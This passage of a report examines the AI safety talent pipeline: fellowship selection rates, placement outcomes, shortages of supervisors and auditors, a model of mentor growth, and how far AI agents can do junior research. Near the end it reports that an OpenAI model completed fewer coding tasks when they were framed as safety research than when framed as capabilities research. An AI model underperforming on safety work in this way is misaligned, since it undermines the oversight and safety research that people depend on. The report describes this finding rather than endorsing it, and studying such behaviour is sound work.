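A PhD is the slowest route. It takes about six years, and newcomers first have to find a professor who will supervise a safety topic. A PhD makes most sense for people who want to lead research, and those who contribute to other people's projects often work without one. Of the 72 former fellows who answered a 2024 MATS survey, 40% had no degree above a bachelor's and 20% had a PhD.

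Introductory courses require much less. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches people about the risks of AI, offered places to 342 of 450 applicants to its 2022 alignment course, according to its report *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. Students completed assigned readings and discussed them in groups. The course cost about £440 per student.

Many people first hear about AI safety from a student group. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and found that these groups reach many young people very cheaply. Kairos, the organisation that supports them, had only three employees until spring 2026. Running a group also gives students experience they can show to employers.

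Technical bootcamps teach practical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a five-week bootcamp in London for people who can already program in Python and know some university mathematics. Students build small language models, study what happens inside them, and learn how to train and test larger ones. ARENA puts its teaching materials online, so anyone can work through them alone. ARENA reports that students on the summer 2026 course estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks.

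Experienced engineers can sometimes skip all this and apply for a job. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises them to first work out which risks they care about, because hiring managers have little interest in good engineers who don't care about any. Security specialists are in particular demand. Zurek cites an analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies called for information security skills.

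Government and policy jobs have stricter entry requirements. Some require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, and people usually have to live in Washington or Brussels. Employers often expect a government internship, since it's hard to learn from books how officials and politicians make decisions. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for this kind of work and guessed that they train several hundred people a year.

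### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for twelve weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. Applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety.

MATS says that applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 first described their background, wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to do experimental work then took tests of research judgement and coding. The coding test takes three to five hours. All applicants who had not been rejected then applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

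Mentors interviewed the applicants who interested them, or gave them a task, and then ranked them. Applicants also ranked the streams. MATS combined the two sets of rankings and sent each successful applicant one offer, much as some countries match new doctors with hospitals.

Some mentors add their own trial. For summer 2026, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda planned a five-week online phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom would continue to the full programme (MATS, 2025). The trial takes everyone far more time than an interview, but it lets the mentor see how people do research.

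MATS selects its mentors as well as its fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. So a shortage of willing mentors didn't limit the size of that cohort, though MATS may not have thought all 87 were suitable.

During the twelve weeks, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the stipend as $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. MATS also pays for travel, housing, computing and most weekday meals.

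Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's support can apply to continue for another 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. The extension pays $7,680 a month, according to MATS. A fellow who takes the 12-month extension spends about 15 months in the programme, which makes it more like a junior research job than a course.

### How do other programmes compare?

The programmes differ most in how much time they take and how much they pay:

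| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Recent intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Berkeley or London | 126 offers, summer 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Berkeley, London or remote | probably 30 or more |
| SPAR | 3 months, at 5–20 hours a week | none advertised | remote | over 200, autumn 2025 |
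| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | none, but covers travel, housing and food | London | 27, summer 2026 |

The pay figure for the Anthropic Fellows Program comes from Anthropic's call for its May and July 2026 cohorts. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, quotes an acceptance rate of about 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, which gives a rough estimate of at least 32 people for the program's intake.

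Anthropic pays its fellows more than twice as much per week as MATS does, but they have to find their own housing. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so they need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, while MATS helps foreigners get an American visa.

Anthropic also uses the programme to recruit, and made full-time offers to over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts. By September 2026 the programme had added tracks in reinforcement learning and in ML systems and performance, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. Work on those tracks could easily be capabilities research, so not every future fellow will be entering safety work.

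SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, began with student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. It suits people who can't leave a degree or a job, and many successful participants had no prior research experience. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, which it described as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then.

Pivotal and LASR Labs both run research programmes from the same London building as ARENA, and some ARENA graduates go on to Pivotal's. At LASR Labs, small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project through to publication, for a stipend of £15,000. GovAI trains people for governance work. Its summer 2027 fellowships are in London and Washington, and the London fellowship has a track for people who work in communications, operations or programme management.

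MATS now also has a residency for more experienced researchers. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000–$285,000 a year, but takes at most 30 people a year.

### How many applicants get in?

Zurek's own research, unpublished when the review came out, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The programmes that release figures are somewhat easier to get into. ARENA had 571 applications for its summer 2026 course and accepted either 5% or 6%, because its report lists both 30 offers and 35 selected participants. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

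Applying more widely clearly helps, but less than it would if each decision were independent. If people in SPAR's first group made 1.5 applications on average, each application had about a 9% chance. Eight independent applications would give a 52% chance of at least one place, well above the observed 33%. Mentors seem to agree somewhat about whom they don't want, and people who apply to many projects may fit each one less well.

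The most detailed figures are for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS and come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Interested at least one mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

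These figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses that isn't on MATS's website. The author probably works for or with MATS, because the collection uses MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next round. An AI system seems to have helped, since one technical note records that a problem was "saved to project memory".

The written conclusions don't always match the data. For instance, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows it fell from 44% to 35%. The simple counts are probably reliable, and agree with MATS's public description of its size, but the interpretations need checking against the tables.

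About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some had probably learned a lot since their last attempt. But people who only just missed a place are also more likely to try again, so the figures don't show how much reapplying improves a person's chances.

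### Why do good applicants get rejected?

Reviewers have very little time for each application. Spending ten minutes on each of MATS's 2,203 applications would take one person nine weeks of full-time work. Zurek heard that most people who run fellowships don't trust AI to assess applicants, but MATS used a language model to grade applications in summer 2026. The model scored people applying to do experimental work on research skill (50%), technical skill (35%) and soft skills (15%), and the scores determined which applicants reached the mentors.

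Reading applications more carefully would help only up to a point, because even a carefully read application only weakly predicts how well someone will do research. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them during the programme. Differences in the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Each comparison involved only 55 to 67 fellows, so these percentages are very rough.

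Suppose applicants' scores explain 25% of the variation in their later performance, a correlation of 0.5, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If two applicants' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread), the higher-scoring one will be the better researcher only 52% of the time. If their scores differ by two standard deviations, this rises to 79%. A quick review can therefore remove many unsuitable people and still be almost useless for choosing between those near the cut-off.

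A large applicant pool puts more people close to the cutoff for acceptance. If MATS offered places to the 126 highest scorers out of 2,203, about 27 others would be within a tenth of a standard deviation below the last person accepted. If the correlation between scores and later performance were 0.5, the 126 would include only about 32 of the 126 applicants who would have done best. Random selection would include about seven of them, so selecting by score is much better, but it would still miss about three-quarters of the best applicants.

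The true correlation could be higher than 0.5 because mentors only rate people who got in, and these people have fairly similar applications. This makes applications look less informative than they would be across the whole pool, which includes many weak candidates. The true correlation could also be lower, because a statistical model that fits several features to about 60 people will find some patterns that are just chance. Interviews and work tests give mentors information that the application lacks, but this doesn't help applicants who are rejected before they reach a mentor.

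*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that Nanda's trial included 14 people whom the central scoring had rejected. Mentors went on to rank eight of them (57%), compared with 8.6% of all applicants. These 14 weren't typical rejects, since Nanda had already picked them out, but the scoring would have excluded eight people whom a mentor wanted after seeing their work.

The coding test raises similar doubts. Across three cohorts, applicants who did well on it were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate the higher-scoring fellows any better. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted could code well enough. A coding test can be useful for excluding people who can't program even if it doesn't predict which good programmers will be better researchers.

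Mentors also look for different things. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant to an earlier cohort who interviewed with twelve mentors and received offers from five, an unusually high number. If that person had applied only to the other seven, they would have been rejected with the same record. SPAR tells unsuccessful applicants that the difference between them and those accepted "can be small".

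Programmes could win back some of these people with little effort. Zurek suggests that they tell rejected applicants when they were good enough for a place, send them a list of similar programmes, and let those who came close go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. Many fellowships have unfilled places, so a shared list of applicants who nearly got in might help the programmes as well as the applicants.

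### Do fellows stay in the field?

MATS used to say that 80% of people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. It now says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The new figure also includes the 2025 fellows, who have had less time to find jobs. If 80% of the older group still work in the field and the 2025 fellows are a third of the total, then about 65% of the 2025 fellows work in it.

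The best-documented evidence comes from a 2024 survey in which MATS asked former fellows from its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, about their careers. Only 46% (72 people) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently.

If the 72 people who replied were 46% of the total, there were about 157 former fellows. About 56 of them said they worked on alignment. The true share was 36% if none of the others did, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field are usually less keen to answer questions about it, so the share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

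MATS staff knew about this problem and said they were also looking up where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. If the newer figures come from that search, they are more reliable than survey figures, though someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work.

A second survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. It was voluntary, and most of the people who answered had stayed in touch or done well. The only detailed account of the results is *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which is from the same unsigned collection as the selection analyses and covers 106 of the respondents. It gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more in the text, but in its table every cohort's share is between 83% and 100%.

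The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at frontier AI companies, and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. Some could belong in both categories, but it's hard to believe that all 18 had joined a frontier company so soon. The author may have misread how the survey recorded employers. Until someone corrects the table, this survey can't be used as evidence for the 80% figure.

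Outcomes from the introductory course are less impressive but clearer. BlueDot Impact looked up all 342 people on its 2022 course, and also surveyed them in January 2024. It found that 123 of them (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who had already been doing so when they joined. Excluding those 18, 105 of 324 people (32%) had entered the field within about two years. BlueDot Impact had an interest in finding a high number, but it tried to trace everyone on the course.

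### Would they have entered the field anyway?

A programme that selects people who already want to work on AI safety will have good results even if it teaches them nothing. Of the 105 people who moved into safety after BlueDot Impact's course, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. BlueDot Impact thinks the course helped them do it sooner or better. It credits the course with changing the careers of most of the other 20, who had shown no interest in working on safety when they applied.

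At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20 who probably wouldn't have done so without it. Even £7,500 is low compared with a year's salary, though it leaves out the students' time and any later training they needed.

ARENA's results need the same caution. At the end of the summer 2026 course, six of its 26 graduates had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA itself reports that all six had received their offers before the course started. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them because of contacts they had made during the five-week course.

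MATS has mostly judged its effect by asking its fellows. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their published research "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and grateful fellows may overstate how much the programme helped. After the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows reported fewer obstacles to a safety career, and the biggest that remained were their publication record and funding. But they can't know how many of the obstacles they overcame they would have overcome without the programme.

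Some effects of training programmes are easier to believe because they depended on people meeting. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. He says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because the founders got to know and trust each other there. A programme that places most of its fellows in jobs they could have found anyway might still be well worth its cost if it occasionally produces an organisation like this.

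The randomness in selection offers a better way to measure the effect. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. If chance largely determined who near the cutoff got an offer, the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list should have had similar prospects. In two years, MATS could compare how many people in each group work on safety. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 17 percentage points between groups this small, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. It would also need to account for people on the waiting list who later got a place or joined another fellowship.

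### Can the field absorb 2,000 fellows a year?

Zurek expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. If 80% of the midpoint went on to work in the field, that would be

2,250 × 0.80 = 1,800 people

in a single year. McAleese's count of organisations and company teams found 1,100 full-time equivalents in the entire field in 2025. At the 40% yearly growth he found between 2022 and 2025, it would add about 440 people in 2026, a quarter of what the fellowships would supply.

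McAleese's count is too low, partly because it leaves out independent researchers, who made up 29% of the respondents to MATS's 2024 survey. BlueDot Impact's figures also suggest that McAleese missed people, since it would be surprising if more than a tenth of everyone in the field had taken a single course in 2022. But even if the true total in 2025 was 2,000, growth of 40% would add only 800 people.

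Some people also take more than one fellowship. Eight of the 26 people who completed ARENA's summer 2026 course came from safety work or another fellowship, and ARENA lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the places its graduates go next. If a fifth of the 2,250 completions are repeats by people who already finished another fellowship that year, that leaves 1,800 different people, and 80% of them is 1,440.

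Neither explanation is enough, and the evidence favours the third, that most programmes place far fewer than 80% of their fellows. If the field has 2,000 people, grows by 40% a year and loses a tenth of its staff each year, it has about 1,000 openings a year. If fellows took every one, 56% of the 1,800 fellows would find work. If the field has 1,100 people, the same calculation gives 550 openings and a placement rate of 31%. The actual rate must be lower still, because some openings go to people who never did a fellowship.

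The leaving rate is a guess, and the field may have grown faster in 2026 than before. But even if it hired only fellows, it would have had to grow by more than 60% from a base of 2,000, or more than double from 1,100, for 80% of them to find places. New funding on the scale of Resolution's grant could speed up growth, but probably not by that much in one year.

Other programmes probably have lower rates than MATS. Zurek thinks MATS's prestige helps its fellows get jobs, and suspects that short or remote programmes do less well. MATS takes about 120 people per cohort, so even three cohorts in a year would be only 16% of the 2,250. SPAR's 80 or so projects in autumn 2025 had room for over 200 people. At the same ratio, its 130 projects in spring 2026 would have taken about 325, nearly three times as many as a MATS cohort. If Zurek's total includes them, a large part of it is people who spent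 a few hours a week on a project alongside their degree or job. Many of them couldn't have started a full-time safety job in 2026.

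## Why do safety jobs stay unfilled when thousands apply?

Safety jobs stay unfilled mainly because the field has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers. An employer with no one free to supervise can hire only people who need little supervision, and few of the thousands who apply can show that they do. Research management, operations, grantmaking and policy jobs are also hard to fill, for related reasons. AI agents already do some of the work of junior researchers. This lets each senior researcher get more done, but the field may then stop training the people who would have become senior.

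### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He concluded that many talented juniors were entering the field but organisations couldn't absorb them. A senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so an organisation may have money for new staff but nobody to supervise them.

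Suppose each senior researcher can supervise at most three juniors, and a nonprofit with three seniors and nine juniors gets a grant to hire eight more researchers. At least two of the eight must be senior to supervise the other six. If all the suitable applicants are juniors, the nonprofit can't hire any of them, no matter how many there are or how good they are.

The interviews are useful but limited evidence. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and most of the interviews concerned technical work. MATS also has an interest in the finding that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. But it gains nothing from reporting that employers can't absorb juniors, since it mostly trains juniors. 80,000 Hours has separately said that technical jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers.

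MATS had a surplus of would-be mentors in winter 2024–25, which seems to contradict the interviews. Supervising a fellow is probably much less demanding than supervising an employee. Someone who enjoys mentoring a fellow for twelve weeks may not have the time or desire to manage a junior employee for three years.

A lack of supervisors doesn't explain every case either. Some of the larger organisations in the interviews clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

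### How employers decide whom to trust

According to the interviews, employers give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know, than to degrees, job interviews or even publications. They are careful because a hire who turns out to need a lot of help will take up time that senior staff don't have.

An invented example shows how much a trusted opinion can matter. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable, meaning they could do it with little supervision. Interviews pass 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others, which leaves 16 suitable and 76 unsuitable candidates. An employer who picked one of them at random would have a 17% chance of picking a suitable one. If a trusted colleague then recommends 80% of the suitable candidates and 10% of the rest, about 13 suitable and 8 unsuitable candidates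 remain, and the chance rises to 63%.

Without recommendations from people it knows, an employer that can't risk a bad hire might reasonably leave a job unfilled despite having 20 suitable applicants. It will fill the job if it has such recommendations, but it will probably pass over a suitable applicant who has never worked with anyone it knows.

Fellowships help because they give newcomers a mentor whom employers may know. Some employers told MATS Research that three months was still too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave out most of the research. METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, already aims for something similar. Its general application form describes a one-to-four-week trial after the work tests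 and interviews.

A cheaper proposal is for every mentor to fill in the same evaluation form when a fellow leaves, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers find ordinary academic references almost worthless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form would help most if mentors were willing to give low scores, but mentors who like their fellows and know that employers will read the form may be reluctant to.

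Research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop unpromising ones, may be the hardest of these to judge. Anthropic tried to measure it with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced safety researchers rated the proposals, and the benchmark records which one in each pair they preferred. At first the researchers' ratings predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was much higher after the researchers discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the judgements they were confident about. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the final benchmark 77% of the time.

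An AI model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than the work of real candidates. Mentors also watch a fellow for months, while the raters saw only a written plan. Still, if experts disagree this much about which experiment is worth doing, one mentor's opinion of a fellow's taste is weaker evidence than employers seem to assume.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts the people whom technical teams want into three types:

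- Iterators run experiments quickly and develop ideas within an existing research agenda.
- Connectors create new agendas, or whole new approaches to a problem.
- Amplifiers make other people more productive, for example by managing researchers, coordinating projects between organisations or turning technical findings into policy.

In late 2025 technical teams mostly wanted iterators because of how safety organisations start. Teichman explained in a reply to a reader that one connector usually founds an organisation around a new agenda, and almost everyone hired afterwards works on it. An organisation of nine might therefore have one connector and seven or eight iterators. It has little use for a second connector, who might want to pursue a different agenda.

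Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the day-to-day experimental work. Demand for amplifiers was already growing because the field was growing. MATS Research adds that training people who can set agendas may do more good than training more people to follow them, whatever employers currently ask for.

MATS had not formally checked the predictions in its earlier hiring report, from May 2024, when a reader asked about them. Teichman's impression was that the report's three types had held up, but that the emphasis was shifting and companies now wanted iterators with exceptional taste. Hiring managers know what they need today but have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, so their forecasts deserve less weight than their descriptions of current vacancies.

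Adverts from 2026 suggest that employers still wanted iterators, provided they were experienced. METR's main research vacancy was on a team that runs and improves its evaluations. In the advert, METR placed execution and software engineering well above research science, and asked for people who could lead large projects from the first idea to delivery.

Frontier AI companies also have safety jobs that outsiders can hardly prepare for. Researchers at these companies test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into products. A change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this product work outside the companies, and it usually requires years of software engineering experience, so the companies tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers. A fellowship graduate has a better chance at a research post,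 especially with expertise in an area such as evaluating language models.

### Which other jobs are hard to fill?

More research managers could ease the shortage of supervisors by leaving senior scientists more time to give scientific advice. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest senior staff to find, and points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. Some people who would be average researchers could probably achieve more as managers, but most training programmes prepare people to do research.

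Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, pay, events and the other work that keeps an organisation running. Employers can recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but for jobs like managing a fellowship they usually want someone who already knows AI safety. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are the scarcest. Zurek reports that employers want someone experienced who cares about the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share it. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford.

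Many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Research fellowships tend to reject people without a research background, so generalists have few ways to gain experience in the field and often get their first job through personal contacts. Information security specialists are also scarce, and very few programmes train people to apply security skills to AI.

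Field-builders need most of the same skills, plus good judgement about what the field lacks. Most student organisers, who would be natural candidates, study computer science and would rather become researchers, who also tend to earn more. Zurek wrote that almost no groups of candidates outside the AI safety community had relevant experience. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no single network brings them together and few have "field-building" in their job title. Another reader still strongly disagreed, pointing out that environmental, labour and religious movements have spent decades recruiting and organising people, and that the Sierra Club alone has a chapter in every American state.

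Zurek's critics have the stronger argument. A committed student needs time to learn how to run an organisation, just as an organiser from another movement would need time to learn about AI. Employers may prefer the student partly because they already know the student. If so, part of the shortage comes from how employers search for candidates.

Zurek cites a former grantmaker's estimate that only about 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects get grants. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 grantmakers distributed $300 million, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million. Some good proposals get no money because nobody has time to assess them. Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, tripled its technical AI safety team in a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten.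 Money from Anthropic's share offering will increase grantmakers' workload.

People disagree about how much experience grantmakers need. 80,000 Hours advises becoming an expert in a field first, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving took the job straight after graduate school, and another has written that juniors can help develop the organization's strategy. A grantmaker who talked to Zurek defended hiring young people by arguing that a senior safety researcher usually has more valuable work to do. That argument depends on the shortage of senior people elsewhere and isn't evidence that juniors choose grants well.

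In governance, employers look for people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Several people MATS Research interviewed had met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist, what powers they have, or how Congress makes laws. Candidates also need to explain technical matters to officials, work with opponents and accept partial victories. Zurek also found high demand for experienced political operators, but the evidence on governance hiring is limited. The fullest public account dates from 2023, and MATS held only a few interviews on the subject.

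The shortage of leaders may be larger than a count of vacancies would show. If a nonprofit can't replace its director, one of its researchers may take over out of duty. That fills the vacancy, but the organisation has lost a researcher and may have gained a poor manager. AI safety researchers have little reason to step forward, since they often have as much pay and status as the people who run the organisation, with less risk.

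### METR's unfilled posts

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, wanted to make its team of 35 many times larger. She said METR could raise enough money for this but could not find enough suitable people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited which questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally. These accounts come from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the article Business Insider published after visiting METR's Berkeley office in July 2026.

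METR has grown little for an organisation with such ambitions. McAleese counted 31 technical staff there in 2025. This excludes any operations staff, so the comparison with 35 is rough, but METR clearly hadn't doubled.

METR's pay is very high for a nonprofit. METR (2026) advertised its main research job at a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and said it might pay much more for very experienced researchers. A later advert, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, offered up to $579,000. Even so, salaries are affordable at this scale. Paying all 35 people $503,116 would cost $17.6 million a year, and paying three times as many would cost about $53 million. Resolution's $160 million grant would cover the larger amount for three years.

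METR encourages people to apply even if they don't seem a perfect fit, but its requirements would exclude most recent fellows. Its research job calls for someone who knows how frontier ML projects succeed and fail, and its job for an engineer to run its cloud systems requires at least eight years of professional experience.

Money may still limit who safety organisations can hire. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that METR pays about as much as AI companies but can't offer shares. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, a one-millionth stake is worth $1 million, or about two years of METR's top research salary, so an experienced researcher who joins METR may give up a great deal of money. METR has enough to pay its salaries but may not be able to outbid the companies, so a larger budget could help if METR used it to make bigger offers.

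Some people will accept lower pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that the public can't see what happens inside the companies, and he wanted to help show that independent checks on them are possible. His move helps METR but doesn't add to the number of safety researchers. Higher pay at METR would increase that number only if it drew in people from capabilities research, ordinary software companies or universities, rather than mainly from other safety teams.

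New laws are about to increase the demand for this kind of work. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a law Illinois passed in July that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A bill under negotiation in Massachusetts in November would go further, requiring yearly audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

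In October, six METR staff received access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees. Assigning six people to each of six companies would take 36 people, one more than METR's whole team in the summer. This is a rough estimate of the staff needed, since other organisations can share the work and the six may not spend all their time at Anthropic.

Painter, who was more hopeful, thought that clear rules might persuade more company staff to join METR and that the field could then expand very quickly. This is plausible for the first few dozen auditors, since people like Benton already have the skills, but less so for hundreds, because the companies need such people too and will respond with better offers. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would let the government do some of the auditing while independent auditors build up their staff.

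### How fast can the number of mentors grow?

The number of mentors can't grow quickly from within the field, because training a mentor takes years and occupies the mentors there already are. A simple model makes the delay visible. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose each mentor trains one person a year, 10% of trainees become mentors five years later, and 5% of mentors leave each year. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

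M(t) = 0.95 × M(t − 1) + 0.10 × M(t − 5)

Here 0.95 × M(t − 1) is the number of last year's mentors who stay, and 0.10 × M(t − 5) is the number of people trained five years ago who now become mentors. In the long run the number of mentors is multiplied by the same factor, λ, every year. Putting this into the equation gives

λ = 0.95 + 0.10 / λ⁴

which has the solution λ ≈ 1.037. The number of mentors grows by about 3.7% a year and takes 19 years to double. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

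| Change | Yearly growth in mentors | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Trainees become mentors after three years | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Only 2.5% of mentors leave each year | 5.6% | 13 years |
| Each mentor trains 1.5 people a year | 6.6% | 11 years |
| Outside recruits add 5% to the number of mentors each year | 7.5% | 10 years |
| 20% of trainees become mentors | 9.1% | 8 years |

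The number of applicants doesn't appear in the equation. As long as every training place is full, another thousand applicants won't change the number of mentors, unless the extra choice lets programmes pick people who are more likely to become mentors. The same is true of a fall in computer science enrolment.

Speeding up careers helps surprisingly little. Cutting the delay from five years to three makes each new mentor available sooner but creates no extra ones. Doubling the share of trainees who become mentors doubles the flow of new mentors. Taking twice as many trainees per mentor would work equally well, but only if the quality of training didn't fall. If each mentor took two people and taught them half as well, so that only 5% became mentors, growth would stay at 3.7%. Research managers could therefore be very valuable. If they let each mentor train three people every two years without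 lowering the quality, growth would rise to 6.6%.

Recruiting experienced people from outside also works well. In a field with 200 mentors, recruiting only ten more a year adds 5% and doubles the growth rate. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post for alignment research, is the kind of recruit who could supervise others fairly soon.

Technical safety staff have been increasing by about 30% a year, far faster than the model's growth rates. For mentors to increase that fast under the same assumptions, each would have to produce one future mentor every year, ten times the assumed rate. So the field must have grown in ways the model leaves out, probably by recruiting many senior people from ML, promoting others after two or three years, and giving each supervisor more people to look after. None of these can continue indefinitely at the same pace. The complaints in the interviews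 are what we would expect if supervisors had already taken on as many people as they can.

### Can AI agents do the work of junior researchers?

If AI agents can run experiments, a senior researcher no longer needs several juniors to test an idea, and a shortage of supervisors does less harm. OpenAI estimates that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human labour, which suggests that something like this is already happening there. The estimate doesn't measure how useful the agents' work is.

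METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the gain. This was capabilities research, where a company can quickly test whether a new model is better. Safety research may benefit less, because it is often much harder to tell whether a model has become safer.

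*TasteVal* (2026) tested AI agents on designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, work that used to need an experienced researcher. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight ML problems and limited computing power. A separate coding agent wrote and ran everyone's code, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts' baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost.

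Efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Over ten months, efficiency grows by a factor of about 10 at the faster rate and 1.6 at the slower one. The MATS interviews took place just before this acceleration, so interviewees had seen only the slower progress when they predicted that AI would reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Demand may therefore fall sooner than they expected.

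The study measured work close to an iterator's job. The problems were fixed in advance and the answers were easy to check. The gains came from moderate improvements to existing methods, not from new ideas, and the study didn't test whether models can choose a good problem. Models seem weaker at that. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, agreeing with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

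This agrees with the employers' prediction that connectors will become more valuable than iterators. But how reliable that prediction is depends on how long models lag behind human experts at choosing problems. Only a year or so ago, models were well behind at designing experiments, and they may catch up at choosing problems too.

Agents also have to try as hard on safety work as on other work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of task was presented as capabilities research.

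### Where would the next senior researchers come from?

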